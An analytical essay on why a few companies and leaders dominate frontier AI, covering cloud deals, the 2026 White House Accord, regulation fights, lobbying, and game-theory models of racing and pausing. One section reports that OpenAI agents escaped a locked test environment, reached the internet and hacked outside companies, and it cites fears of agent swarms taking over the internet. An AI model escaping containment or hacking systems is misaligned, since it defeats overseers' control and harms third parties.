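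If the authorities had blocked the deals, there might be fewer frontier developers today. OpenAI and Anthropic needed billions of dollars and a great many chips, and few companies could supply both. Google could pay for its own models, so it would probably have gained most if its two main challengers had run short of money or chips. One of the companies in the FTC study wrote that only a few developers could go beyond the best existing models, and that partnerships with cloud companies were an important way to get enough compute. The authorities can more fairly be blamed for the terms of the deals than for allowing them. They could have allowed the investments but banned exclusivity, the early-release clause and the sharing of sensitive data, which would have left about the same number of developers and made them more independent.

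### The White House Accord and the laws beside it

On 29 September 2026, six executives signed the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence in front of Trump. Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord* lists them as Sundar Pichai of Google, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Elon Musk for xAI and Jensen Huang of Nvidia. Satya Nadella of Microsoft and Jeff Bezos of Amazon attended but did not sign, so two of the three largest cloud companies are not part of the accord.

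The Accord asks each company for four layers of control:

- technical controls that monitor what its models can do, above all in cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and that keep them from hacking other systems
- an internal team that checks whether those controls work
- an outside auditor or evaluator that checks them too
- an independent committee of the board that receives both sets of findings and makes sure the company fixes any problems

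Nobody can enforce the document, which Trump called "morally binding". The companies choose their own auditors, and Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that there is no common testing method. Amodei told reporters that the document was only "a start", while the White House adviser David Sacks presented it as the industry accepting responsibility for safety, according to Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*.

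The fourth layer comes closest to addressing concentrated power inside a company, but it would probably have the least effect where that power is greatest. Musk has enough votes at SpaceX to replace the directors, so an independent committee there could oppose him only as long as he tolerated it. Such a committee might matter more at OpenAI, where Altman has no voting control.

Several governments do have binding rules. Since August 2025, the European Union's AI Act has required developers of general-purpose models to document them, and those whose models pose "systemic risk" must also test for and reduce serious dangers. The European Commission has been able to enforce these duties since August 2026. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act require large frontier developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents. Illinois also has a law, SB 315.

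| Rule | Main threshold | Largest penalty | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| White House Accord | The six companies that signed | None | Voluntary |
| EU AI Act, rules for general-purpose models | Systemic risk presumed above 10²⁵ training operations | 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | Commission can enforce |
| California SB 53 | More than 10²⁶ training operations; most duties only with revenue above $500 million | $1 million per violation | In force |
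| New York RAISE Act | Large frontier developers | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 |

California's largest fine equals about eight minutes of Anthropic's revenue at its third-quarter rate, while the EU's could reach $2 billion, or 11 days of revenue. California's fine alone gives a company little reason to obey the law, though it might do so to protect its reputation.

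The EU Act and the two state laws don't limit a developer's size, its links with cloud companies or its founders' voting power. They affect concentration mainly by limiting what the people who control a developer can decide on their own. Where the law sets no requirement, those people decide how much testing is enough and when to release a model. Weak laws therefore help explain how much power comes with running one of these companies, but do little to explain why there are so few of them.

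The charge of inaction is weaker against the states than against the federal government. California's AI law has been in force since January 2026, and state officials have had other forms of leverage, as when the attorneys general of California and Delaware approved OpenAI's restructuring in 2025. The federal government has no comparable statute and has spent much of its effort trying to stop states from regulating AI.

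### Washington against the states

Federal preemption means federal law overrides state law on the same subject. The technology industry has wanted it for AI because developers would then face one set of rules. Congress has so far refused, and in July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on state AI laws from a budget bill.

The administration then tried to override state AI laws without Congress. In December 2025 Trump signed an executive order that directed the attorney general to set up a task force to challenge those laws in court. The order also withheld some broadband money from states whose AI laws the administration considered onerous. In July 2026 the FTC asked for comments on a proposed statement that federal regulation overrides laws like Colorado's where they conflict. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a civil liberties group, replied that the agency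 has no authority to preempt state law. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) describes these moves and notes that none of them is a statute.

They have had effects anyway. xAI and the Justice Department sued over Colorado's 2024 AI law, and the state replaced it with a weaker one in May 2026 before any court had ruled. In Utah, the Republican state representative Doug Fiefia introduced a bill to require safety plans, incident reports and whistleblower protection at frontier developers. The White House wrote to the leader of the state senate that the bill was "unfixable". Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026) reports that a state House committee had passed it without dissent and that it then died in the senate. The bill did not seem to hurt Fiefia with voters. In June he beat a sitting state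 senator in the Republican primary with 69.5% of the vote.

Congress has moved closer to the states' position. A House draft in June would have preempted state AI laws for three years (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026). In July, the draft's two sponsors introduced the narrower FRONTIER Act, which would stop states only from adding duties on risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. In November, its Democratic sponsor, Lori Trahan, proposed changing this to "floor preemption", which would let states keep stricter laws. Her Republican co-sponsor, Jay Obernolte, had not agreed by the start of December.

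The November elections improved the states' position. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Democrats won at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate. Those majorities are too small to override a presidential veto on their own, so a strict federal law still needs either Trump's signature or many Republican votes. Governors of both parties have asked Congress to leave states room to protect consumers, workers and children, according to PYMNTS's *Governors Urge Congress to Preserve State Authority in National AI Framework*.

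### How an industry shapes its own rules

Regulatory capture happens when regulation comes to serve the regulated industry instead of the public. A company can bring this about without bribery by deciding which problems officials talk about, supplying most of the facts they rely on, paying people to argue its case, or hiring officials when they leave office. Officials can end up agreeing with an industry because they rarely hear from anyone else who understands it.

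Wei, Ezell and colleagues (2024), in *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?*, interviewed 17 AI policy experts about industry influence on AI policy in the United States. Fifteen mentioned agenda-setting, 13 advocacy (which includes lobbying), 10 industry influence over academic research, and nine the management of information. They worried mainly that capture would lead to no regulation, weak regulation, or rules that favoured some goals too heavily over others. The study records what informed people suspected in 2024. It could not measure how often industry influence changed a decision, and the interviews took place before almost all the laws and fights described above.

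Several later events fit its categories. The Accord is an example of agenda-setting, because its signatories will meet to write standards that may become the first draft of later laws. The information category is harder to observe from outside, but on the day of the signing the New York Times reported that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. Regulators who learn about such warnings from a newspaper can't act on them in time.

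The Computer & Communications Industry Association, a trade group that represents large technology companies, estimates that preempting state AI laws would save the federal government about $600 billion by 2035. Most of this is extra tax revenue that the group expects from faster adoption of AI. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) points out that the figure depends on the group's own assumptions about adoption and productivity. A legislator without an economist on staff would struggle to produce a rival estimate.

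The industry's most valuable win may be on chip exports. Lau and colleagues report that Nvidia's chief executive lobbied for months before the administration agreed in December 2025 to let the company sell its H200 chips to approved Chinese customers. Commerce Department agents were also investigating one of Nvidia's large customers for suspected smuggling until the company's lawyers contacted them, and the case then went to the Justice Department. The Commerce Department says it followed proper procedure, and the timing alone doesn't prove otherwise.

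### Lobbying and election money

Federal lobbying by the independent developers is recent and still fairly small. OpenAI reported spending about $260,000 in 2023, $1.8 million in 2024 and $3 million in 2025. Anthropic also spent about $3 million in 2025. Meta spent about $26 million, but that covered many subjects besides AI.

Elections have drawn far more money. Leading the Future, a political committee that can raise and spend unlimited sums, started in 2025 with more than $100 million in commitments. Its backers include Brockman and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, and it favours light national rules. Its first target was Alex Bores, who had sponsored the RAISE Act in the New York state legislature and was running in the 2026 Democratic primary for the state's 12th congressional district. Such spending can deter other legislators whether or not Bores wins, because they can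 see that sponsoring a similar law might make them targets too.

However, the industry was funding both sides. In February 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, a group that supports candidates who want stronger AI rules. This doesn't fit the simple explanation that the industry buys weak regulation. Sacks has argued that Anthropic stirs up fear of AI to get rules its smaller competitors can't afford. Anthropic's support for regulation could also be sincere. Donations look the same in either case, so telling the two apart requires examining how the rules Anthropic supports would affect a smaller company.

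The money did not produce a friendly Congress. In an NBC exit poll, more than half of voters said AI and data centres weighed heavily on their choice of candidate, and the incoming Democratic committee chairs have promised to investigate AI companies. The trade group also lost in Connecticut, where the governor signed a broad AI law that the group had asked him to veto. Most of the industry's clear successes have come through the White House or with its help. The industry therefore has influence, but well short of control over regulation as a whole.

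### When regulation protects the leaders

The opposite complaint is that governments would have made concentration worse by doing more. Complying with a rule is often a fixed cost, and fixed costs favour large firms for the same reason that training costs do. Suppose that audits and reports cost a developer $5 million a year. That is less than 0.01% of revenue for a company the size of Anthropic and 25% for a start-up with sales of $20 million. The start-up's bill grows if every state adds its own requirements. *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) reports that Matt Schruers, who heads the trade group, made this argument in December. His large members would benefit from a single weak standard, so the claim should be checked, but not dismissed for that reason alone.

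Thresholds address much of this problem. California reserves most of its duties for companies with revenue above $500 million, for which the hypothetical $5 million bill would be at most 1% of revenue. The FRONTIER Act would cover only developers that train models with more than 10²⁶ operations. DeepSeek trained V4-Pro with roughly a tenth of that, just under the level at which the EU presumes systemic risk (though the Commission can also designate smaller models). So a follower that catches up cheaply would escape most of these duties. The leaders would bear them, which if anything makes it slightly more expensive to be first.

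Licensing is more dangerous for competition. A company that needs a licence can't sell anything until an official approves it, and established firms have the staff, contacts and safety record to get approved first. They may also help decide what counts as safe. Altman proposed licensing the most capable models when he testified to a Senate subcommittee in May 2023, when OpenAI was well ahead of everyone else. The EU Act and the California and New York laws don't require licences. The warning about entrenchment is therefore a good argument against some proposed regulation but a weak one against most existing regulation.

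Some defenders of light regulation reject the word "failure." Ferguson argued that hasty regulation could strangle the technology or drive it to hostile countries, and the White House has asked Congress for a "minimally burdensome" national standard. On this view, officials knew that a few companies were gaining power and judged that slower progress would be worse. Whether or not that was good policy, government is still part of the explanation, because a deliberate decision to leave an industry alone can affect its structure as much as an oversight can.

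Government policy may have had little effect on the industry's structure. Lina Khan, who chaired the FTC when it began its study of the cloud partnerships, was far more suspicious of large technology companies than her successor, but the agency didn't sue over any of the three deals under either of them. She left days after the staff finished the study, so nobody knows what she would have done with the findings. The EU has had stricter rules for longer, and Europeans still rely mostly on the same American developers. The comparison is imperfect because those developers earn their money worldwide, and one region can't easily change how many of them there are.

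### Which came first

The economist Mancur Olson explained why small groups often win political fights against large ones, and his reasoning suggests that concentration leads to capture. Suppose that a favourable rule is worth B to an industry of n equal firms, and that a campaign to get it costs C. Each firm gains B ÷ n, so a single firm will pay for the whole campaign if

B ÷ n > C

If a rule is worth $1 billion to an industry of five equal firms, each gains $200 million, and any one of them would pay for a $50 million campaign to get it. With 50 firms, each gains only $20 million and would prefer to let another firm pay. If the same rule costs the public $1 billion, that is about $3 per American, too little for most people even to find out about it.

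The timing suggests that lobbying followed market concentration. At the end of 2023, OpenAI and Microsoft already received more than two-thirds of spending on foundation models, yet OpenAI had spent less on federal lobbying that year than a senior researcher might earn. Its lobbying grew after its sales did. Amazon, Google and Microsoft had large lobbying operations long before ChatGPT, but they had paid for them with money from earlier concentration in search, online shopping and software.

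Although regulatory capture didn't create this concentration of power, it can help preserve it. A developer with a large market share can protect its profits by spending part of them on lobbying for weak rules, or for rules that hinder newcomers. There is more evidence for the first than for the second. Weak rules give the leaders of these companies more freedom, but they give new competitors the same freedom, which Moonshot and DeepSeek have used to get within months of the frontier.

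## The case that no developer can stop racing alone

Weak rules let frontier developers move as fast as they like. In 2026, several of their leaders said they would prefer the whole industry to move more slowly, but they mostly kept going. The usual structural explanation is that they face a collective-action problem, in which each party does best by acting in a way that leaves all of them worse off.

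### Why each company races

Suppose two developers, A and B, each choose between racing and restraint, which means taking as long as safety work needs. The numbers show how good each outcome is for each developer, with A's first.

| | B restrains | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A restrains | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| A races | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

If developer B holds back, developer A gets 3 for holding back too and 4 for racing. If B races, A gets 1 for holding back and 2 for racing. A does better by racing either way, and so does B, so both race and get 2, when both could have had 3 by holding back. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma, and Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) applied the term to the developers.

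Fear of a catastrophe may not persuade a developer to stop racing. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) models a race in which a disaster would hurt both sides, whoever caused it. Neither side can protect itself by letting the other win, so the expected loss is the same whether it races or stops, and doesn't affect its choice. But this assumes that one side's restraint does little to make a disaster less likely. If two racing companies are much more dangerous than one, stopping reduces the expected loss, which gives each company a reason to stop.

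Companies also make this choice more than once, which gives restraint a better chance. Suppose each company restrains until the other races, and then races forever. The first to race gets 4 once and 2 in every later round, instead of 3 each time. If it values each round at a fraction d of the one before, restraint pays when

3 ÷ (1 − d) ≥ 4 + 2d ÷ (1 − d)

which simplifies to d ≥ 0.5. If the other company needs two rounds to notice the cheating, d has to be at least about 0.71. Secrecy therefore makes restraint harder. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) cites a similar result by Fudenberg and Koh, who found that hidden capabilities make a slower pace harder to sustain. Restraint also fails if a company expects the first winner to stay ahead for good, because then there are no later rounds in which to punish it.

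### How a race thins the field

Both companies are still there at the end of this game, so it explains why they move fast but not why power concentrates. Explaining concentration takes a further step, which people who blame it on racing often leave out.

Economists have a standard model for it, the Tullock contest. In this model, n equal rivals spend money to win a prize worth V, and each one's chance of winning is its share of all the spending. Each rival keeps spending more until an extra dollar buys less than a dollar's worth of extra chance. At that point each spends V(n − 1) ÷ n². Since each wins with probability 1 ÷ n, it expects to have this much left:

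V ÷ n − V(n − 1) ÷ n² = V ÷ n²

When entry costs F, a company will stay only if V ÷ n² is at least F, so at most √(V ÷ F) companies will stay in the contest.

With a prize of 100 and an entry cost of 4, five companies can stay. Each spends 16 on the race and expects to have 4 left, which just covers the entry cost. If the entry cost rises to 25, only two can stay.

With fixed costs alone, the market could support many more companies. If companies shared earnings of 100 and each had to recover a fixed cost of 4, there would be room for 25. The contest leaves room for only five, because they spend 80 of the 100 trying to beat each other. Growth also makes less room for new companies in the contest, since the prize has to quadruple before the number of companies can double.

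The model assumes that the rivals are equally good, that they care only about money, and that one of them takes the whole prize. The last assumption is the most doubtful for AI. The lead on Epoch's capability index has changed hands often, and companies in second or third place still earned billions, which is closer to sharing a market than winning a prize. But spending depends on the prize executives expect. An executive who thinks the first company with self-improving AI will leave everyone else behind may spend as if the winner would take everything, even if that turns out to be wrong.

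The model also takes the entry cost as given. But racing may well raise that cost, because each company trains a larger AI system sooner than it otherwise would, and a newcomer then has to match it.

### Racing to the precipice

The best-known model of an AI race, *Racing to the precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), is about the danger of the race rather than how many developers remain in it. In the model, n teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and µ, and chooses a level of safety s between 0 and 1. The team with the highest c − s wins, so a team can make up for low capability by cutting safety. The winner's AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

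A team gets 1 if its own AI succeeds and 0 if there is a disaster. If another team succeeds, it gets 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. At e = 0 a team doesn't mind who wins, and at e = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

In the simplest case, nobody knows any team's capability, including their own. A team that cuts safety by a tiny amount raises its chance of winning by that amount divided by µ, and winning is worth s × e more to it than losing. The cut also makes a disaster more likely if the team wins, which happens one time in n. The gain and the loss balance at

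s = µ ÷ (e × n)

or at full safety if this comes to more than 1. More teams mean less safety, because a team that will probably lose anyway has little reason to worry about the risks it would run as the winner.

Armstrong and colleagues also worked out what happens when each team knows only its own capability, and when every team knows the capabilities of all the teams. Their formulas give the following chances of disaster for µ = 2 and e = 1.

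| Number of teams | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

Knowing how capabilities compare increases the risk, because a team that knows it is only just ahead will cut safety to stay there. When all teams know each other's capabilities, the leader's safety level equals its lead over the second team divided by the enmity between teams, e, up to full safety, so a team far in front can be careful. For five teams that don't know any team's capabilities, halving e reduces the risk from 60% to 20%.

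Adding teams doesn't always raise the chance of disaster. If teams know only their own capability, the weak ones take the risks, and the winner is less likely to be weak when there are many teams. At µ = 5 and e = 0.5, the chance of disaster falls from 3% with two teams to 1.3% with five.

For most situations, though, Armstrong and colleagues recommended encouraging teams to merge. Reasoning about races can therefore be used to defend concentration. OpenAI's 2018 charter similarly promises that if a safety-conscious project that shares its values comes close to building human-level AI first, OpenAI will stop competing and start helping. This would end the race by leaving one fewer independent developer.

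We can't conclude from the model that this would be a good trade, because the only disaster it includes is an accident, and it leaves out what the merged team might do with its power. In November 2026, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, argued nearly the opposite of the charter in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. They said competition helps prevent a concentration of power and rejected a race with a sole winner.

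They also began publishing a measure of OpenAI's progress to give the industry a common yardstick. Such openness usually adds to the danger in the Armstrong model, but it makes restraint easier to sustain in the repeated game. The repeated game seems more relevant if companies are trying to agree on a slower pace, and Armstrong and colleagues also noted that secrecy can hinder trust.

### What the leaders said in 2026

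In July 2026, OpenAI's AI agents escaped a locked testing environment, reached the internet and hacked at least two companies, including Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Altman said the breach forced OpenAI to pause training, according to Axios. He later said developers might have to slow down to give society time to adapt.

A week after OpenAI disclosed the attack, 1,134 employees of leading AI companies published a letter called "Pacing the Frontier". The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI* reports that the signers included chief executives and chief scientists. Simon Willison, a software developer and blogger, later recorded 1,324 signatures. The signers asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools for pacing automated AI development. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US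 frontier* defines pacing as controlling when developers in a jurisdiction may build AI above a specified level of capability.

The letter fits the collective-action account. Its signers wanted a way for everyone to slow down together, and they did not ask their own employers to go first. OpenAI endorsed the letter as a company but said the need for pacing would come "at some point in the future", in a statement quoted in thezvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the*.

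*We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) went further on 12 September, arguing that developers had to slow down now. Amodei thought calls for a pause in 2023 had made little sense because the models of that time were too weak for anyone to learn much from them about controlling stronger ones. He changed his mind because AI was speeding up its own development and the Hugging Face attack had shown what a swarm of misaligned agents would do. He feared that a more capable swarm might take over the whole internet within six to 12 months. He thought an extra year or two of safety work before AI reached critical levels could greatly reduce the risk.

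His plan had three steps: outside evaluators embedded in each company, coordination among developers in democratic countries, and coordination with authoritarian governments. Anthropic committed only to the first. Infobae's *El CEO de Anthropic escribió lo mismo que el investigador que renunció* (2026) objected that this only lets others watch what Anthropic does, while any slowing depends on someone else. That description is fair, but a company that believed it was in a prisoner's dilemma would do the same.

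Siddiqui's *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (2026) reports that Altman had already used a staff meeting to discuss coordinating a voluntary pause with rivals. Within hours of Amodei's essay he wrote, "I agree with Dario that we need to pace the frontier", and promised to bring in evaluators too. Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman Voices Support for 'Pacing' AI Development* (2026) reports that he expected the shift towards safety to have drawbacks but to be worth it. Musk wrote "Dario is right" and reshared an interview in which he had suggested that competitors review each other's models before release. Demis Hassabis, who leads Google's AI laboratory, called the essay the "right path forward". Business Standard's *From AI race to AI brakes* adds that Hassabis had proposed an industry standards body that could eventually coordinate a slowdown.

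According to a September report in ETV Bharat, however, Zuckerberg implied that an industry-wide slowdown wasn't necessary and pointed out that Meta had delayed a Muse model over safety and security concerns. If he is right, a company that needs more time can take it, contrary to the collective-action account.

The endorsements did little to slow product launches. International Business Times' *OpenAI vs Anthropic vs Gemini vs Grok* lists three on 7 and 8 October: a small Claude model from Anthropic, a new ChatGPT interface from OpenAI and a workplace agent from Google. These launches are weak evidence of bad faith, since developers can sell finished products while training the next generation more slowly. The pace of training after the endorsements is a better test.

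### How much room a pause takes

In September, OpenAI paused the training and evaluation of its most capable models, which it said came "at a real competitive cost", and gave no date for resuming. Anthropic, which had dropped an earlier pledge to pause, also slowed down. On 30 November, Amodei (2026) announced several voluntary steps in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. The biggest competitive sacrifice among them, a training delay, made the headline of Lotz (2026), *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*. Anthropic had put off pre-training its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to better protect the model's weights and improve its alignment, meaning how reliably it does what its developers intend. Amodei said that no incident or suspected incident had prompted the delay, as quoted in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused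 For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026).

Read literally, the two-company table predicts that developers never pause. A weaker version of the argument allows pauses only while rivals aren't gaining, but that doesn't fit well either. In the month that OpenAI paused, Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5. Google then released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), a repost and far from an ideal source. Anthropic decided on its delay during those weeks and told investors about it on 26 October.

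The pauses were short, however. Amodei called six weeks very substantial in a race where American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. Epoch's figures support this, since the median stay at the top of its index was about seven weeks. American developers have a longer lead over Chinese developers, which Amodei puts at no more than six to 12 months in most cases. A six-week pause uses up about a quarter of a six-month lead.

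Both companies also stopped at a convenient moment. OpenAI had launched its flagship GPT-6 Astra earlier in September. Anthropic released Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on 9 November, and its smaller-scale research continued during the delay, as UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) notes. A developer with a strong new product can wait for a while. Anthropic's longest delay, when it held back its Mythos model from February to June, fits the same pattern. Amodei said this delay probably used up a significant part of a lead of several months. In the Armstrong model, too, a leader can trade its lead for safety.

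Outsiders can't confirm the latest delay. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* points out that only Anthropic knows when training was due to start, and only Anthropic will decide when its safety work is good enough. The critic behind the blog still believes there was some delay, because a false statement in the October filing would carry legal risk. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, raised the same problem after the summer's pauses, telling Fortune (2026) that the industry needs "predictable, verifiable pacing" and not just ad hoc decisions.

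Restraint may also be worth more than the table assumes. Anthropic's shares rose about 7% on the morning of the announcement, though a stock index was adding the company that day, which forced some funds to buy. Amodei describes a slower benefit. He asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which safety practice attracted them to Anthropic, and says those companies then become much more interested in that practice. He calls this a race to the top. If careful companies attract better staff and more trust from customers, restraining alone is worth more than 1, and if it is worth more than 2, racing is no longer always the best choice.

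Anthropic's own rules give a rough idea of how much competition still limits it. The company now waits 14 days before using a new frontier model for research on making later models more capable. Amodei wants Congress to make every frontier developer wait 60 to 90 days, roughly four to six times as long. Some of the difference could be empty talk about a law that may never pass. But one would also expect a difference if Anthropic wants to be more careful and is worried about falling behind.

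The leaders could therefore choose to pause for weeks or a few months. No developer has yet paused long enough to fall clearly behind, so we can't tell from 2026 what any of the leaders would do in that position.

### Whether the leaders made the race

Developers often justify racing by saying that someone worse will build the technology if they don't. Amodei wrote in September that not building it "simply places AI in the hands of authoritarian powers", and his November essay repeats that authoritarian states must not get there first. On the structural account, developers who make this argument are describing a constraint they face. Critics reply that racing is a choice, and that people help create a race by repeatedly saying there is one.

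In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) dispute the payoffs this case assumes. They argue, mainly about powerful nations, that racing to build human-level AI is in nobody's interest, because it makes a catastrophe more likely and winning may not let the winner dominate the losers. They think cooperation, perhaps with some deterrence, would bring most of the same benefits at much less risk.

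If they are right, the table's payoff of 4 for racing alone is too high. Suppose it is only 2.5. A company still does better to race if its rival races, but it now does better to restrain itself if its rival does, so its choice depends on what it expects the rival to do. If A thinks B will restrain with probability p, restraint is worth 1 + 2p to A and racing is worth 2 + 0.5p, so A should restrain when p is above two-thirds.

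In this second game, a chief executive who says that rivals will never stop can push p below two-thirds and bring about the race he predicted. In the original table, what he says makes no difference, because racing is best whatever the other company does. The objection is therefore only as strong as the case for the lower payoff. That case is weaker for companies than for countries, because a company that races alone might take most of a very profitable market.

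Leaders can also speed up a race by taking part in it. thezvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, argues that Anthropic's attempt to lead on both capability and safety induces others to race on both. The gain in safety doesn't justify the faster capability race if the safety standard at the top is still far too low. Amodei partly concedes the point, saying that a leading company can pull others towards better practices more forcefully, "but being ahead also accelerates the field".

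Leaders who sincerely believe in the race would behave the same way as leaders who merely find the belief convenient, so their motives are hard to judge from outside. The threat from competitors is at least partly real. Chinese developers are only months behind American ones, and Google would have had the money and the chips to build frontier models if Anthropic had never existed. Someone else would very probably have built powerful AI, but they might not have built it as soon, and they might not have been a worse developer.

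## The case that particular leaders are the cause

Costs, weak rules and racing may explain why only a few companies lead in AI, but not who controls them. The strongest case that particular leaders are the cause is that a few individuals wanted control of a technology they expected to decide the future, were unusually good at getting it, and then weakened or outlasted the checks others had placed on them.

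Most of the evidence concerns OpenAI and two of its founders, Sam Altman and Elon Musk. Many of the people involved testified under oath in the spring of 2026 in Musk's lawsuit against the company. That April, The New Yorker published an investigation of Altman by Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz, who had interviewed more than 100 people and obtained internal documents. The public rarely sees this kind of material from a private company.

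The individual explanation has to show how a leader's conduct led to control, not just that the leader had bad character. A company run by a dishonest chief executive might have grown just as large under an honest one. Supporters of this explanation point to fights over who would own OpenAI, money raised on personal credibility, different promises to different audiences, and a board that didn't know enough to do its job.

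### The fight over who would control OpenAI

OpenAI began as a check on Google's power. In May 2015, Altman emailed Musk to propose a Manhattan Project for AI, as Marantz recounts in WNYC Studios' *Sam Altman’s Trust Issues at OpenAI*. Altman and Musk didn't want a profit-seeking company to be the first to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do any intellectual task a person can, so they made OpenAI a non-profit.

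By 2017 OpenAI's founders needed far more money for compute and were discussing forming a for-profit company. Musk, who gave OpenAI $38 million in its early years, wanted to control it. International Business Times' *Musk-Altman Feud Latest* (2026) reports that in early 2018 he proposed taking a majority stake or merging OpenAI into Tesla. Altman, Greg Brockman and their co-founder Ilya Sutskever refused.

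The founders' emails from September 2017, which became public through the lawsuit, are the best evidence of what each of them wanted. Sutskever wrote to Musk and Altman on behalf of himself and Brockman. He told Musk that the proposed structure gave him a path to "unilateral absolute control" of AGI. He argued that OpenAI existed to prevent an AGI dictatorship, so it was a bad idea to create a structure that allowed one. He also had doubts about Altman. He asked Altman why the title of chief executive mattered so much to him, said that his reasons kept changing, and asked how AGI related to his political goals.

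Musk had written a week earlier that he would have initial control but that this would change quickly. He replied to Sutskever that the others should either start something of their own or keep OpenAI a non-profit. At the trial he presented himself as the defender of the original mission, according to Axios' *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial* (2026). Altman testified that Musk had wanted profit and control, with control passing to his children after his death. But Tech Brew reports that Altman also said Musk wanted total control "initially". The two sides therefore agree that Musk asked for control at the start, but disagree about whether he would have given it up.

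Altman had an obvious reason to make Musk look bad in court. His memory of the remark about the children therefore deserves less weight than the emails, which the founders wrote years before anyone sued.

The emails also show a limit of the structural explanation. The price of compute forced the founders to look for investors, but it didn't require one founder to control the company, and three people were able to prevent that. Musk left OpenAI's board in 2018 and founded xAI in 2023. Through SpaceX's shares, he now has the kind of control that his co-founders denied him, and he might well have had it at OpenAI if they had accepted his terms.

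### A pitch for every audience

Altman has never claimed to be a great scientist, but Marantz told WNYC Studios that Altman had a talent for bringing researchers and investors together. In 2015, some of the people most capable of building advanced AI were also the most frightened of it. Altman appealed to them by saying that he was frightened too and offering them a non-profit that would put safety ahead of speed. Sutskever turned down $6 million a year from Google to join the non-profit.

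Particular leaders could have mattered to OpenAI's recruiting because a new laboratory with no product can't outbid Google for staff and has to offer something other than money. Much of what OpenAI offered was a promise that its leaders would behave differently, and whether people believed that promise depended on who made it.

Altman's credibility probably mattered less as OpenAI grew. The company had raised $122 billion in a single funding round by the time the New Yorker article appeared, but by then investors could look at its revenue and try its products. Anthropic also raised very large sums, under a chief executive with a different reputation. Altman's persuasiveness therefore explains how OpenAI got started better than how big it became.

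Farrow and Marantz make the more serious charge that Altman changed the pitch to suit the listener. Farrow said most of their sources had found that they couldn't rely on what Altman told them, even when he had no reason to deceive anyone. In one story, Altman told colleagues he was a champion ping-pong player, which he says was probably a joke, and turned out to be among the worst in the office.

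The larger examples are harder to dismiss, though several have an innocent explanation. In February 2026 Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use its models for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance. According to Marantz, Altman publicly backed Anthropic's position while privately negotiating for the same contract. This was consistent if he was asking for the same limits. Altman also urged Biden administration officials to regulate AI more heavily, then embraced the Trump administration's push to build faster. He may have changed his mind or adapted to a new government, as most of the industry did.

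Microsoft's complaint is more specific. OpenAI reaffirmed Microsoft's exclusive rights to provide certain models, and on the same day announced a deal with Amazon that Microsoft executives thought would violate those rights. David Remnick, who interviewed Farrow and Marantz for WNYC Studios, cited press reports that Microsoft was considering a lawsuit. The companies later issued conciliatory statements, and in its announcement with Amazon, OpenAI promised a new product that would avoid the conflict. If Altman did promise the same thing to both companies, this would show how the method can produce power. Each promise brings in money or computing capacity before anyone has to reconcile them, but only while the recipients don't know what the others were promised.

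Altman's public view of regulation also differs from his company's lobbying. In April 2026 he wrote that the democratic process must remain more powerful than companies. Platformer's *Sam Altman's second thoughts* contrasts this with OpenAI's campaign to stop SB 1047, a California AI safety bill that the governor vetoed, and its efforts to weaken the EU's AI Act. OpenAI also backed an Illinois bill that would have protected developers from liability for serious harm if they published safety reports and did not cause the harm intentionally or recklessly. The columnist discloses that his fiancé works at Anthropic, but the lobbying is a matter of record. It fits a structural explanation just as well, since companies with very different leaders also lobby against rules that would cost them money.

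One email is more directly about competition. On 1 October 2022, two months before ChatGPT, Altman told OpenAI's board that he wanted to release a language model about as capable as GPT-3 that people could run on their own computers. He wanted to do it before Stability, a rival developer, could. In the email, which Willison reproduces from the trial exhibits, Altman wrote that releasing the model would discourage others from publishing similar ones and that it "makes it harder for new efforts to get funded".

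This is good evidence that Altman thought about keeping competitors out, because he wrote it himself, but it does little to show that he succeeded. OpenAI didn't release such a model at the time, Meta published its first Llama model a few months later, and investors went on to fund many new developers. Altman's motive isn't entirely clear either. OpenAI had long argued that publishing powerful models could be dangerous, so he might have seen discouraging others from publishing them as a safety measure. Safety doesn't explain as well why he would want to make it harder for them to raise money.

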